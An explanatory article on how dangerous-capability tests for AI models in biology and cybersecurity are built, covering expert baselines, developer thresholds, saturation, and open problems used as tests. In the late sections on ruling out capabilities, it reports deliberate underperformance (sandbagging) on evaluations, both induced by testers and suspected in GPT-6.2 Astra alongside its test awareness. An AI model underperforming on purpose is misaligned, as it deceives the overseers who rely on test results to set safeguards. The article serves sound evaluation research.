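# Building dangerous capability tests harder than human experts can pass

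## Dangerous capability tests and the expert level

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Some are written exams on laboratory work; others give the model access to a computer system and record whether it breaks in. Developers run them on new models before release, often alongside government institutes and nonprofit evaluators, and use the results to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. For several years, evaluators usually compared a model's score with a human specialist's. Leading models now beat most specialists on many of the tests, and test builders disagree about what to do next.

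Alignment tests, unlike dangerous capability tests, measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous if it obeys someone who wants to build a weapon.

### From a threat to a test

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", no matter how impressive it is. Test design therefore starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and what currently stops them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to write scenarios that name the attacker, the technique, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, then mark the stages where a model's help would matter most. How much that help matters depends heavily on the attacker. A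 model that gives good advice on lab work changes little for a state laboratory, which already employs trained virologists, but it could change a great deal for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September 2026, gives an example of this derivation. It considers a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that wet-lab skill is one of the main things such a person lacks, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. OpenAI therefore tests the model with four sets of questions on those skills. For one set, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs transcribed 52 protocols they had used, introduced realistic errors and described the failed results. The model has to find and fix each error.

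Twelve other PhD scientists answered the same 156 questions. Their results give an expert baseline, which is the score that human specialists reach on the same tasks under stated conditions. OpenAI took the group's 80th percentile, 36.4%, as its "indicative threshold", and Astra scored 48.4%. No single result is decisive, but Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four question sets, and OpenAI decided to treat it as having the capability. OpenAI acknowledged that this conclusion might change after studies of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it.

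### What the thresholds require

Developers use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. A capability threshold is a level of ability, named in a developer's safety policy, that triggers stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began in 2023 as a set of "if-then" commitments to adopt stricter protections if a model exceeded a certain level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each domain, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs robust safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For Critical models, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It derives both levels from threat models of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The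 cybersecurity wording uses the term "zero-day", which means a software vulnerability unknown to those who maintain the software.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Relation to expert level |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, to "novice" actors (people with a basic relevant technical background), so that they can create known biological or chemical threats | Below: specialists already have the knowledge |
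| Biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector"; or, connected to laboratory equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved | Mostly above: the person who gets the help is already an expert |
| Cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Around: professionals do this work, and the added danger is volume |
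| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention; or devise and execute novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | Above: the breadth exceeds any one professional, and the methods are new |

The wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but two weeks later it repeated the Critical cybersecurity conditions in *Path to Astra* (2026) and announced that Astra met them.

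Anthropic's closest counterpart to Critical biology is its threshold for the production of novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic revised this threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, effective 26 May 2026, to follow the threat it has in mind more closely, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). A version from March 2025 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. This threshold is also above expert level, since such programmes presumably employ experts.

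Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An independent summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, lists the misuse domains as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind said it sets the levels by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. Each level therefore depends on the least demanding path and has no fixed relation to human skill. For weapons that people already know how to make, the capability required is probably below that of an expert.

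### How far models have passed the experts

The longest public series of comparisons between models and experts comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent professional experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models first beat the biology baseline at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best of them scored 60% higher than the baseline in relative terms, or about 61%.

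The margin was wider on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. The best systems scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who scored 44%, and every frontier model that AISI was then testing outperformed the experts. Models did not outperform the experts at troubleshooting from photographs until mid-2025. These are strong results, but the experts got more than half of the open-ended questions wrong, so outperforming them requires less than mastery of the subject.

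The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cybersecurity skills on tasks graded by human experience, from technical non-expert to apprentice (less than a year), practitioner and expert (typically more than ten years). The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In late 2023, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks, and no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the newest expert-level figure, a 73% success rate for a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Because each task tests a particular skill in isolation, AISI also builds simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps together.

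Later results in biology are similar. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, found that OpenAI's June 2026 model outscored every human expert on each of four knowledge tests. But on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, a set of 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, OpenAI found that Astra scored 41.4%, below the 80th percentile of 54% among 19 PhD scientists.

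Refusals complicate all such comparisons, because developers train models to decline hazardous questions and a refusal looks like a wrong answer. On one of OpenAI's multiple-choice sets, Astra scored 63.3% against an expert mark of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score became 90%. So Astra either trails the experts on this test or beats them, depending on what the refusals conceal. (The 80% is itself generous to the humans, since it takes the most common expert answer to each question and so pools the knowledge of the group.)

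A better remedy is to test a safeguards-off variant, a version of the model without refusals or blocking filters. The result can depend on which of these the tester removes. When SecureBio tested a launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the external filters off, the model still refused one task on screening DNA orders because it had been trained to refuse. The "railfree" variant, which also lacked the learned refusals, got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that task.

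### Showing a capability and ruling it out

One working exploit shows that a model can write exploits, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have written a poor prompt, supplied the wrong tools or stopped the model too early. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, without altering the model itself, and the success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI got models to do this by instructing them to, but did not catch one doing it unprompted during its test runs. OpenAI describes its test scores as a lower bound on what a model can do.

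Yet a developer that wants to release a model under lighter safeguards has to rule out a dangerous capability, which means using the model's failure on a test as evidence that it lacks the capability. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 at High in cybersecurity because the model could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous attacks from end to end. When the evidence is inconclusive, developers tend to act as if the model had reached the higher level. OpenAI applied the High safeguards to GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet stricter security rules, and extended monitoring to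 all of the model's agentic uses. Later that month, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Evaluators rely partly on judgement where tests fall short. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

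Much of this difficulty comes from saturation, which occurs when leading models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them or rules out a dangerous capability. For this reason, OpenAI has retired two of the cybersecurity tests it used for the High threshold and is considering retiring two of its four biology sets. A harder test helps rule out a capability only if its task is no harder than the harmful act it stands for, or is a step that nobody attempting the act could skip. OpenAI reasons this way about a new biology test in which the model predicts how mutations alter a well-studied human protein. This is a proxy task, a harmless task chosen because it needs the same skills as a hazardous one. The prediction is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that does badly at it probably cannot manage the design either.

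For the same reason, tests above expert level are of limited use for the High biology threshold. A novice who wants to make a known threat needs knowledge that ordinary specialists have. A model could supply that knowledge even if it failed every question those specialists can't answer, so failing the test wouldn't show that the model is below the threshold. Harder tests are more clearly useful for the Critical thresholds, which concern harmful acts that most or all experts can't carry out.

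### Three meanings of "harder than experts"

Test builders use the phrase for tasks that differ a good deal in what they measure and in how anyone could grade them.

Some tests contain questions that most specialists can't answer but a few can. SecureBio's World-Class Bio test covers niche knowledge that only a handful of people in the world have, and SecureBio recorded a score of 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Virology Capabilities Test, on which most virologists do poorly, is another example. Grading is straightforward because the expert who writes a question can also write the answer key. A high score is harder to interpret, because some human could answer each question and the model's advantage may be that it covers hundreds of narrow specialisms at once.

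A task may instead be too much for any individual to finish in the time allowed, though a team or a longer effort could finish it. The difficulty then comes from the amount of work, so a tester can create or remove it by changing the deadline. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber tasks rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that it was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, according to CSIS, AISI was reporting a doubling every few months.

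Finally, a test may use a task that no human has done. Finding a zero-day in current software is an example, at least as far as its maintainers know. No expert can supply an answer key in advance, so the tester needs another check, such as running the exploit to see whether it works. The lack of a human success is also weak evidence that the task is hard, since nobody may have tried it.

The Critical thresholds use these meanings to different degrees. In biology, a new threat is by definition something no human has made. The cybersecurity threshold also requires new vulnerabilities, but in "many" hardened systems, and a large enough team of professionals might well find those given enough time.

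## The case for harder questions written by experts

When models saturate a test, the obvious response is to ask specialists for harder questions, and developers still do this. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, presents 750 life-science tasks written by experts and argues that most biology tests ask narrow knowledge questions, while real research is often ambiguous.

The main argument for having specialists write the questions is that they know which steps matter. Someone who has grown viruses for years has seen where beginners go wrong and can write a question about that point. Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio aims each test at a single capability, so it can assemble a set of tests for a given route of attack and reuse individual tests if the threat changes.

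Specialists also supply an answer key for grading, which lets evaluators run the same questions on every new model at little cost. Other specialists can take the test too, and their scores help people outside the field interpret a model's result. A policymaker learns much more from hearing that a model outscored 94% of virologists than from hearing that it scored 43.8%.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

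That score comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio built the test by recruiting virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. The 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with a photograph or other image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

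Other experts then reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts with web search and removed those they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio excluded general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. The questions mostly cover standard techniques that researchers use every day for beneficial work but that could also help someone misuse a virus.

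SecureBio partly accepts the objection that a person needs a lot of expertise just to ask such detailed questions. It replies that tutorials and ordinary chatbots can take a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the test covers the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced help. This is a reasonable argument for the test's relevance, though it depends on what virologists believe about beginners. The test does not measure whether the advice improves anyone's experiments, so SecureBio planned laboratory studies to find out.

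To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions tailored to their declared specialties. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on their own question sets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, placing it in the 81st percentile. To SecureBio's surprise, an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had already passed the median virologist in February 2024. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models on the text-only questions and seven other biology tests. The top score on the virology questions rose more than fourfold across models released between November 2022 and April 2025.

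Scores have kept rising since. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, beating every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. Once a model outscores every expert, its percentile among them can't show further improvement, even though almost half the marks are still available.

According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's November 2026 model scored about 61% on the original VCT, about three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra, with refused questions excluded from both figures. It also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version that SecureBio designed to be more resistant to shortcuts, meaning ways to reach the right answer without the knowledge. If the high scores on the original had depended mainly on shortcuts, the model should have done worse on VCT-v2. Its similar score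 is good evidence that the knowledge is real, unless the new questions are easier in some other way.

### How much a score of 22% means

The experts' scores look very low for people working in their own specialties, partly because of the answer format. The test can take open-ended answers, but it usually uses a multiple-response format. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes each VCT-v2 question as having four to ten statements. The model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, with no partial credit.

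Under this rule, small errors lower scores sharply. Suppose a virologist judges each statement correctly 80% of the time and makes errors independently. On a question with seven statements, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions of VCT-v2. Someone who judged 93% of the statements correctly would score about 60% under the same assumptions. So the large gap between virologists and the best models could reflect a much smaller gap on individual statements.

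The calculation is only illustrative, since real errors cluster and the number of statements varies. But it is a reason not to interpret 22% as the share of virology that virologists know.

### Trusting a key that most experts miss

There is reason to trust the answer key even though most virologists gave a different answer on most questions, because the people who wrote and checked it had advantages over the people who took the test. A writer who bases a question on personal experience may know how the experiment turned out. A reviewer examines a proposed answer, which is easier than finding one.

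*GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives some evidence that experts can sometimes recognise a right answer they failed to give. People who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. Non-experts scored 34%, after spending more than half an hour per question on average with full access to the web.

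SecureBio interprets each answer key as a record of what a few virologists agreed on. Individual virologists are worse than expected at identifying that consensus, and models are surprisingly good at it, presumably because their training data includes many specialists' views. This explains the results well, but it also limits what the test can measure, because a model that answers correctly loses the mark when the consensus is wrong. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models' answers consistently differed from the key, and began to ask how to measure progress on topics where experts are no longer a reliable standard.

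The consensus may also be weaker than it looks. Donoughe, who wrote *When AI outgrows our best scientists* on leaving the leadership of SecureBio's AI group, reports there that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree, even on topics they consider uncontroversial. Three other reviewers might reject an answer key that the first three approved.

The models' answers provide a partial check on the answer keys. Seven statements allow 128 selections, so a model is very unlikely to match a key by luck. GPT-6.2 Astra matches about 61% of the keys, and most of those are probably sound, or at least reflect something the model also learned from the literature. This check would miss a mistake shared by the whole field. The other 39% or so are an unknown mix of hard questions and faulty keys. The strict format makes faulty keys more common because one misjudged statement makes the whole key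 wrong. If experts misjudged only 2% of individual statements, about 13% of seven-statement questions would have a faulty key, and a perfect virologist would score about 87%.

Anthropic faced the same problem with BioMysteryBench, a set of tasks that involve analyzing real biological data. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, up to five experts tried each task. At least one expert solved each of 76 tasks, but none solved another 23. Anthropic had already removed four tasks because of flawed wording, and it acknowledged that the 23 might be impossible or just extremely difficult. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* reports that its latest models solved many problems the panel could not. Each such success is evidence that the task was sound, but it remains unclear whether the tasks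 that neither the experts nor the models solved can be solved at all.

### World-Class Biology and the other knowledge tests

SecureBio has since built three more knowledge tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test applies the VCT's approach to pathogens that an expert panel judged especially worrying. World-Class Biology tests niche knowledge and includes both harmless and dual-use material. The GPT-5.5 scores below come from SecureBio's April 2026 assessment.

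| Test | Questions | Human reference | GPT-5.5, pre-release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | Average of 22.1% in own specialties | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Median below 33% | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Median below 31% | 64.7% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Mean below 14% | 53.2% |

World-Class Biology is the hardest of the four for people. Its 96 questions cover 46 research scenarios, with one to six questions per scenario. They involve designing experiments, interpreting findings, and working out what a result in one species implies for another. The model writes its own answer, and a grader checks it against a rubric of points it must include and errors it must avoid. Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, says in Donoughe's post that experts score so low because the questions often depend on insights that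 are unpublished or hard to search for. Mueller compares the test to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

Questions that are harder for people are not always harder for models. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Biology but only about 54% on the VCT when run without the Codex agent software. Reflection's open-weight Beam model shows the opposite pattern, with 37.9% on World-Class Biology and 52% on the text-only part of VCT-v2. The formats differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, an author can't assume that a question written to stump colleagues will also stump a frontier model.

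GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on World-Class Biology and on the molecular biology test, though it improved on the VCT and slightly on the pathogen test. When one model satisfies the rubric on a question and a later model does not, the question is probably answerable and the later model missed it. Some of the newer model's remaining headroom on World-Class Biology is therefore likely to reflect real difficulty rather than errors in the key. This reasoning does not apply to questions that every model gets wrong, and a rubric can also fail a correct answer that reaches its conclusion by a route the question's author did not foresee.

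Results on the pathogen test are harder to interpret. All 13 models with downloadable weights in Reflection's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%, and the top five were within a single percentage point of each other. Stronger closed models have done only a little better. The scores might be this close because the remaining questions are difficult, or because a good share of the answer keys are wrong. An evaluator could find out by showing new specialists the key and the models' preferred answer for each disputed question, without saying which is which. I expect the answer to matter a good deal, because this test is the closest to the threat and barely separates the leading open models.

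### Finding, vetting and paying the authors

A test like this depends on people who already have demanding jobs. SecureBio found many of its virologists at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting, because it is hard to write a cold email that explains enough about the project and is still interesting. In an FAQ for prospective question writers, SecureBio offers payment per question, with no minimum number. It also offers a $200 bonus for referring another specialist, provided that person submits at least five questions good enough for the final dataset. SecureBio invites writers to continue if their first set of questions is suitable. It forbids them to draft with language models, partly to keep the material out of training data. Some employers restrict paid outside work, so SecureBio also offers other forms of acknowledgement, including co-authorship for people who contribute extensively.

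*GPQA* tied pay much more closely to the quality of each question. A writer got $10 for a question, another $20 for each expert who answered it correctly, and $15 for each non-expert who got it wrong. The writer got a further $30 if both experts were right and at least two of the three non-experts were wrong. A writer could therefore earn at most $125 per question from these payments. Expert validators got $10, plus another $10 for a correct answer.

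This payment scheme is a clever way to get questions that are both difficult and objective, but it works badly above expert level. If a question is so hard that both validating experts miss it, the writer can earn at most $55. To get such questions, a project has to reward something else, such as an explanation that convinces reviewers after they have seen the answer.

Test builders also compete with companies that want expert work for training when they recruit question writers. The platform micro1, for example, recruits credentialed professionals for both training and evaluation tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) analysed micro1's data on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of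 tasks than for the easiest quarter, after controlling for field, credentials and experience.

### The scarcity objection

Esposito and Zhang use these figures to argue more generally that harder questions will become steadily more expensive. In their model, a question separates models best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading ones. The easier questions saturate first, and saturation happens faster when models have seen the questions during training. Test builders therefore have to keep writing questions that match the leading models' ability, where each increase in difficulty costs more than the last.

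Esposito and Zhang argue that few people can write such questions. An author needs deep knowledge of the field, judgement that nobody can reduce to rules, and an understanding of how AI models fail and how to design a test. They call this group the "evaluative 1%". Ten thousand less expert writers can't replace a hundred of these people, they say, because the larger group would mostly produce questions that models already answer.

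The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Rising marginal cost is an assumption of the model, and the pay data come from a platform with no stated coverage of virology or cybersecurity. A premium of 28 percentage points would make hard questions more expensive but not unaffordable. But the data only cover people who accepted the work, so they can't show how many suitable authors exist or how many turned it down.

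The model also concerns tests meant to separate the leading AI models. A dangerous capability test may only need to establish whether an AI model has reached a fixed threshold. If that threshold is no higher than an ordinary specialist's level, the builder does not have to keep making the test harder as AI models improve. The scarcity objection is therefore strongest for the Critical thresholds.

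Test builders can respond by recruiting experts from narrower specialties. Biology has many of these, and someone may know more than anyone else about one technique without being exceptional in general. But few people can then review the question or provide a baseline. In SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, the only expert to outscore the model on World-Class Biology had answered just two questions. Narrow knowledge is also less likely to matter to an attacker, so builders have to check that each question still concerns a step an attacker would need.

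A team of specialists can write harder questions than a single author can, by combining their knowledge in a question that none of them could answer alone. Each specialist can check their own part of the answer key, but checking how the parts fit together is harder because the question is designed so that nobody on the team is expert in all of them.

Builders can also try draft questions on current models and keep only those the models fail. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) recommends that leading models start at between 0.1% and 10% on a new test. It cites advice from Ofir Press, who created the software test SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models would still score zero after improving threefold. When SecureBio published the VCT, o3 already scored 43.8%, far above the recommended maximum of 10%.

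Discarding the questions a model answers correctly raises the share with wrong answer keys, because the model fails those too. Suppose 5% of the drafts have a wrong key, and the model answers 60% of the sound questions but never matches a wrong key. After filtering, about 12% of the remaining questions have a wrong key, or about a third if the model answers 90% of the sound questions. So the better the model, the more carefully experts have to check the remaining questions. Filtering also favors questions that the particular model used is weak on, so that model scores lower than an equally able rival. SecureBio and *GPQA* avoided this bias by screening questions against non-experts with web access, but questions that non-experts fail may be easy for a model.

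Money is a further constraint. Esposito and Zhang argue that private test builders invest too little, because they bear the full cost of a good test while much of the benefit goes to regulators and the public. SecureBio has addressed this by drawing on several sources of funding. The Frontier Model Forum supported the VCT, and Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report a multi-year philanthropic grant, government contracts, and licences bought by several frontier developers. The licences help pay for new questions, but they also make an evaluator partly dependent on the companies whose models it tests.

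More money and better recruitment can't remove the limit Donoughe describes. Once models outperform the most capable scientists, those scientists can no longer write the answer key. SecureBio is therefore also working on tasks that experts can't do but whose answers people can check, such as predicting the result of an experiment nobody has run yet.

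## The case for problems nobody has solved but whose answers can be checked

Testers can grade an answer they could not have produced, as long as checking it is much easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes a couple of dozen trial divisions by hand, but confirming that 83 and 97 are right takes one multiplication. For numbers with several hundred digits, the difference in effort is so large that some widely used encryption relies on it.

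Testers can check a model's answers to many open research problems, even though no human has solved them. A test built from these problems isn't capped at the level of the best experts, and the model can't have memorized a solution that didn't exist when its training ended. The tester also avoids a weakness of very hard expert-written questions, which need specialists to agree on an answer key.

All of this depends on a good checker. The main candidates are a proof checker, a program that runs, a laboratory measurement, and a result that researchers have obtained but not published.

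### Four ways to check an answer

Proof checkers such as Lean are the strictest of these. They are programs that check whether each step of a proof written as code follows from the axioms or earlier results. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that usually takes far less work than following the whole proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on open mathematics problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. When a paper comes without a proof in code, people have to check it by reading.

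A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Human readers can easily miss a wrong sign, but a proof checker would reject the step that depends on it. The withdrawals also show why a tester shouldn't count each paper as a separate success, since one mistake can invalidate several.

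For some problems outside mathematics, a tester can check the answer by running a program. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, which are equations used in digital signatures. Each curve came with a seed, a 160-bit number that determines part of the equation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, which led to years of speculation. The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them by hashing a joke sentence, which means running it through a function that turns text into a scrambled number of fixed length. People looking for the seeds' origin followed this story and never found the sentence.

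*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke sentence. Claude solved it in under half an hour. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from the computer's clock.

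*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, confirmed it by writing his own version of the procedure. The procedure starts the generator with the time in seconds, reads 20 bytes at a time, and tries each block as a seed until one gives a valid curve. When the clock is set to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd block is the seed of P-256, one of the standard curves.

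A match like this is almost impossible by luck. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and every seed on Valsorda's list appears within the first 8,000 blocks. Multiplying the two gives about 500 billion candidates, and the chance that any of them would match a given 160-bit number is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. An ordinary computer can search 500 billion candidates, so the hard part was thinking of the right place to look.

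Even an answer known to be correct can be incomplete. Valsorda's list has 21 seeds that pass the known criteria, but the NSA used only ten of them, and he found no good explanation for why it chose those ten.

Laboratory measurements can grade answers that no computer can verify. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that the company's models designed proteins using reasoning and code. In one experiment, small proteins were designed to bind to a chosen target. Nobody can be sure in advance whether a new protein will bind, so a laboratory has to make it and test it. OpenAI found evidence of binding across five targets.

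This kind of check is slower and less reliable than a proof checker. Suppose an assay reports binding for 10% of a model's designs. If 2% of the designs that don't bind test positive, nearly a fifth of the apparent successes are false. Laboratories can reduce such errors by repeating the measurement, at extra cost. Judging how good the model is also requires comparing its success rate with another, such as the rate for specialized protein-design software on the same targets.

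A low success rate can still matter if a user can test many designs. If each design had an independent 10% chance of binding, a user who tested 20 would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one that worked. In practice, the chances differ by target, and designs for the same target may fail together.

The remaining option is to ask for a result that somebody already has but hasn't published. OpenAI did this in Bio-Probe, an exploratory test for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). OpenAI collected 21 private results from experiments that seven academics had run in 2025 or 2026. The model receives the experimental context and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

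Strictly speaking, these problems are solved, but only a few people know the answers. This gives Bio-Probe some of the advantages of both approaches. The model can't have read the results, and the tester can grade its predictions without waiting for a laboratory. The answer key comes from the researchers' measurements instead of expert opinion, although an experiment can also give a misleading result. Even an ideal forecaster would get some predictions wrong, because the context might not contain enough information to determine the outcome.

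With only 21 results, Bio-Probe can't measure this skill precisely. If each result gave one yes-or-no question, someone flipping a coin would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time, so a model with 14 correct predictions might have no skill. A model could also do well by noticing that most hypotheses fail, or that most of the ones researchers bother to test succeed. A tester should therefore compare it with a forecaster who gives the same probability every time. Results from the same laboratory may also resemble each other, which would make them less informative than 21 independent ones.

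### What twenty failures can rule out

Ruling out a dangerous capability depends on a model's failures, and failures on open problems are especially hard to interpret.

Suppose a tester draws 20 problems from a large pool and the model solves none. If the model's true success rate across the pool is p, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model would solve less than about 14% of the pool.

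Some problems in the pool may be impossible, though. A mathematical problem may be beyond every known technique, there may be no protein with the requested properties, and a program may not contain the flaw that the model is looking for. If only 30% of the problems are solvable, an overall rate of 14% corresponds to a rate of about 46% on the solvable ones. So a model that failed all 20 problems might still be able to solve nearly half of the solvable ones.

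If only 10% of the problems are solvable, failing all 20 doesn't rule out any level of ability with 95% confidence. Even a model that could solve every solvable problem would fail all 20 about 12% of the time, because the tester would have drawn only unsolvable ones.

Using more problems helps, but the number needed rises quickly as the share of solvable problems falls. To show that a model's success rate is below 5% on questions known to be solvable, a tester needs 59 failures in a row. If only 30% of the problems are solvable, the tester needs about 200. The tester usually doesn't know what the share is.

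The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's mathematics release. If all 4,000 problems were within reach of some existing technique, the model made progress on 9% of them. If only 30% were within reach, it made progress on about 31% of those. These figures include partial progress, so the rates for full solutions are lower.

A model may also fail on purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and scored slightly lower on the tests for the High biology threshold. Mowshowitz worries that the model underperformed on purpose, though mostly because of a general concern about this behavior. A tester can notice and investigate when a new model misses a question its predecessor answered, but that comparison isn't available for a problem no model has ever solved, so a deliberate failure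 there looks the same as a real one.

Testers can learn more from failures by including some problems whose answers are known but private, like those in Bio-Probe. If a model solves these but fails the open ones, testers know the software and prompts were adequate. If it fails both, something may be wrong with the setup. The comparison doesn't show how many of the open problems can be solved.

If someone later solves an open problem, testers learn that it was solvable and can reinterpret the failures of every model that tried it. But the solution may come years after a developer had to decide whether to release a model.

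### Unknown difficulty and a shrinking supply

Nobody knows how hard an open problem is for a model until the model tries it. The elliptic-curve seeds had puzzled people for decades, and Valsorda offered a bounty of about $12,000 for them, but Claude solved the problem in less than half an hour. By contrast, another company's model made no reported progress on more than 3,600 of the 4,000 mathematics problems.

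The seeds may have been a special case, since people were following a false lead that Claude was never given. Still, a tester who ranked problems by how long they had been open would have put this one near the top. Experts can write test questions at several levels of difficulty, and testers can calibrate that difficulty by giving the questions to people. With open problems, testers can estimate difficulty only by asking specialists to guess or by seeing which models succeed.

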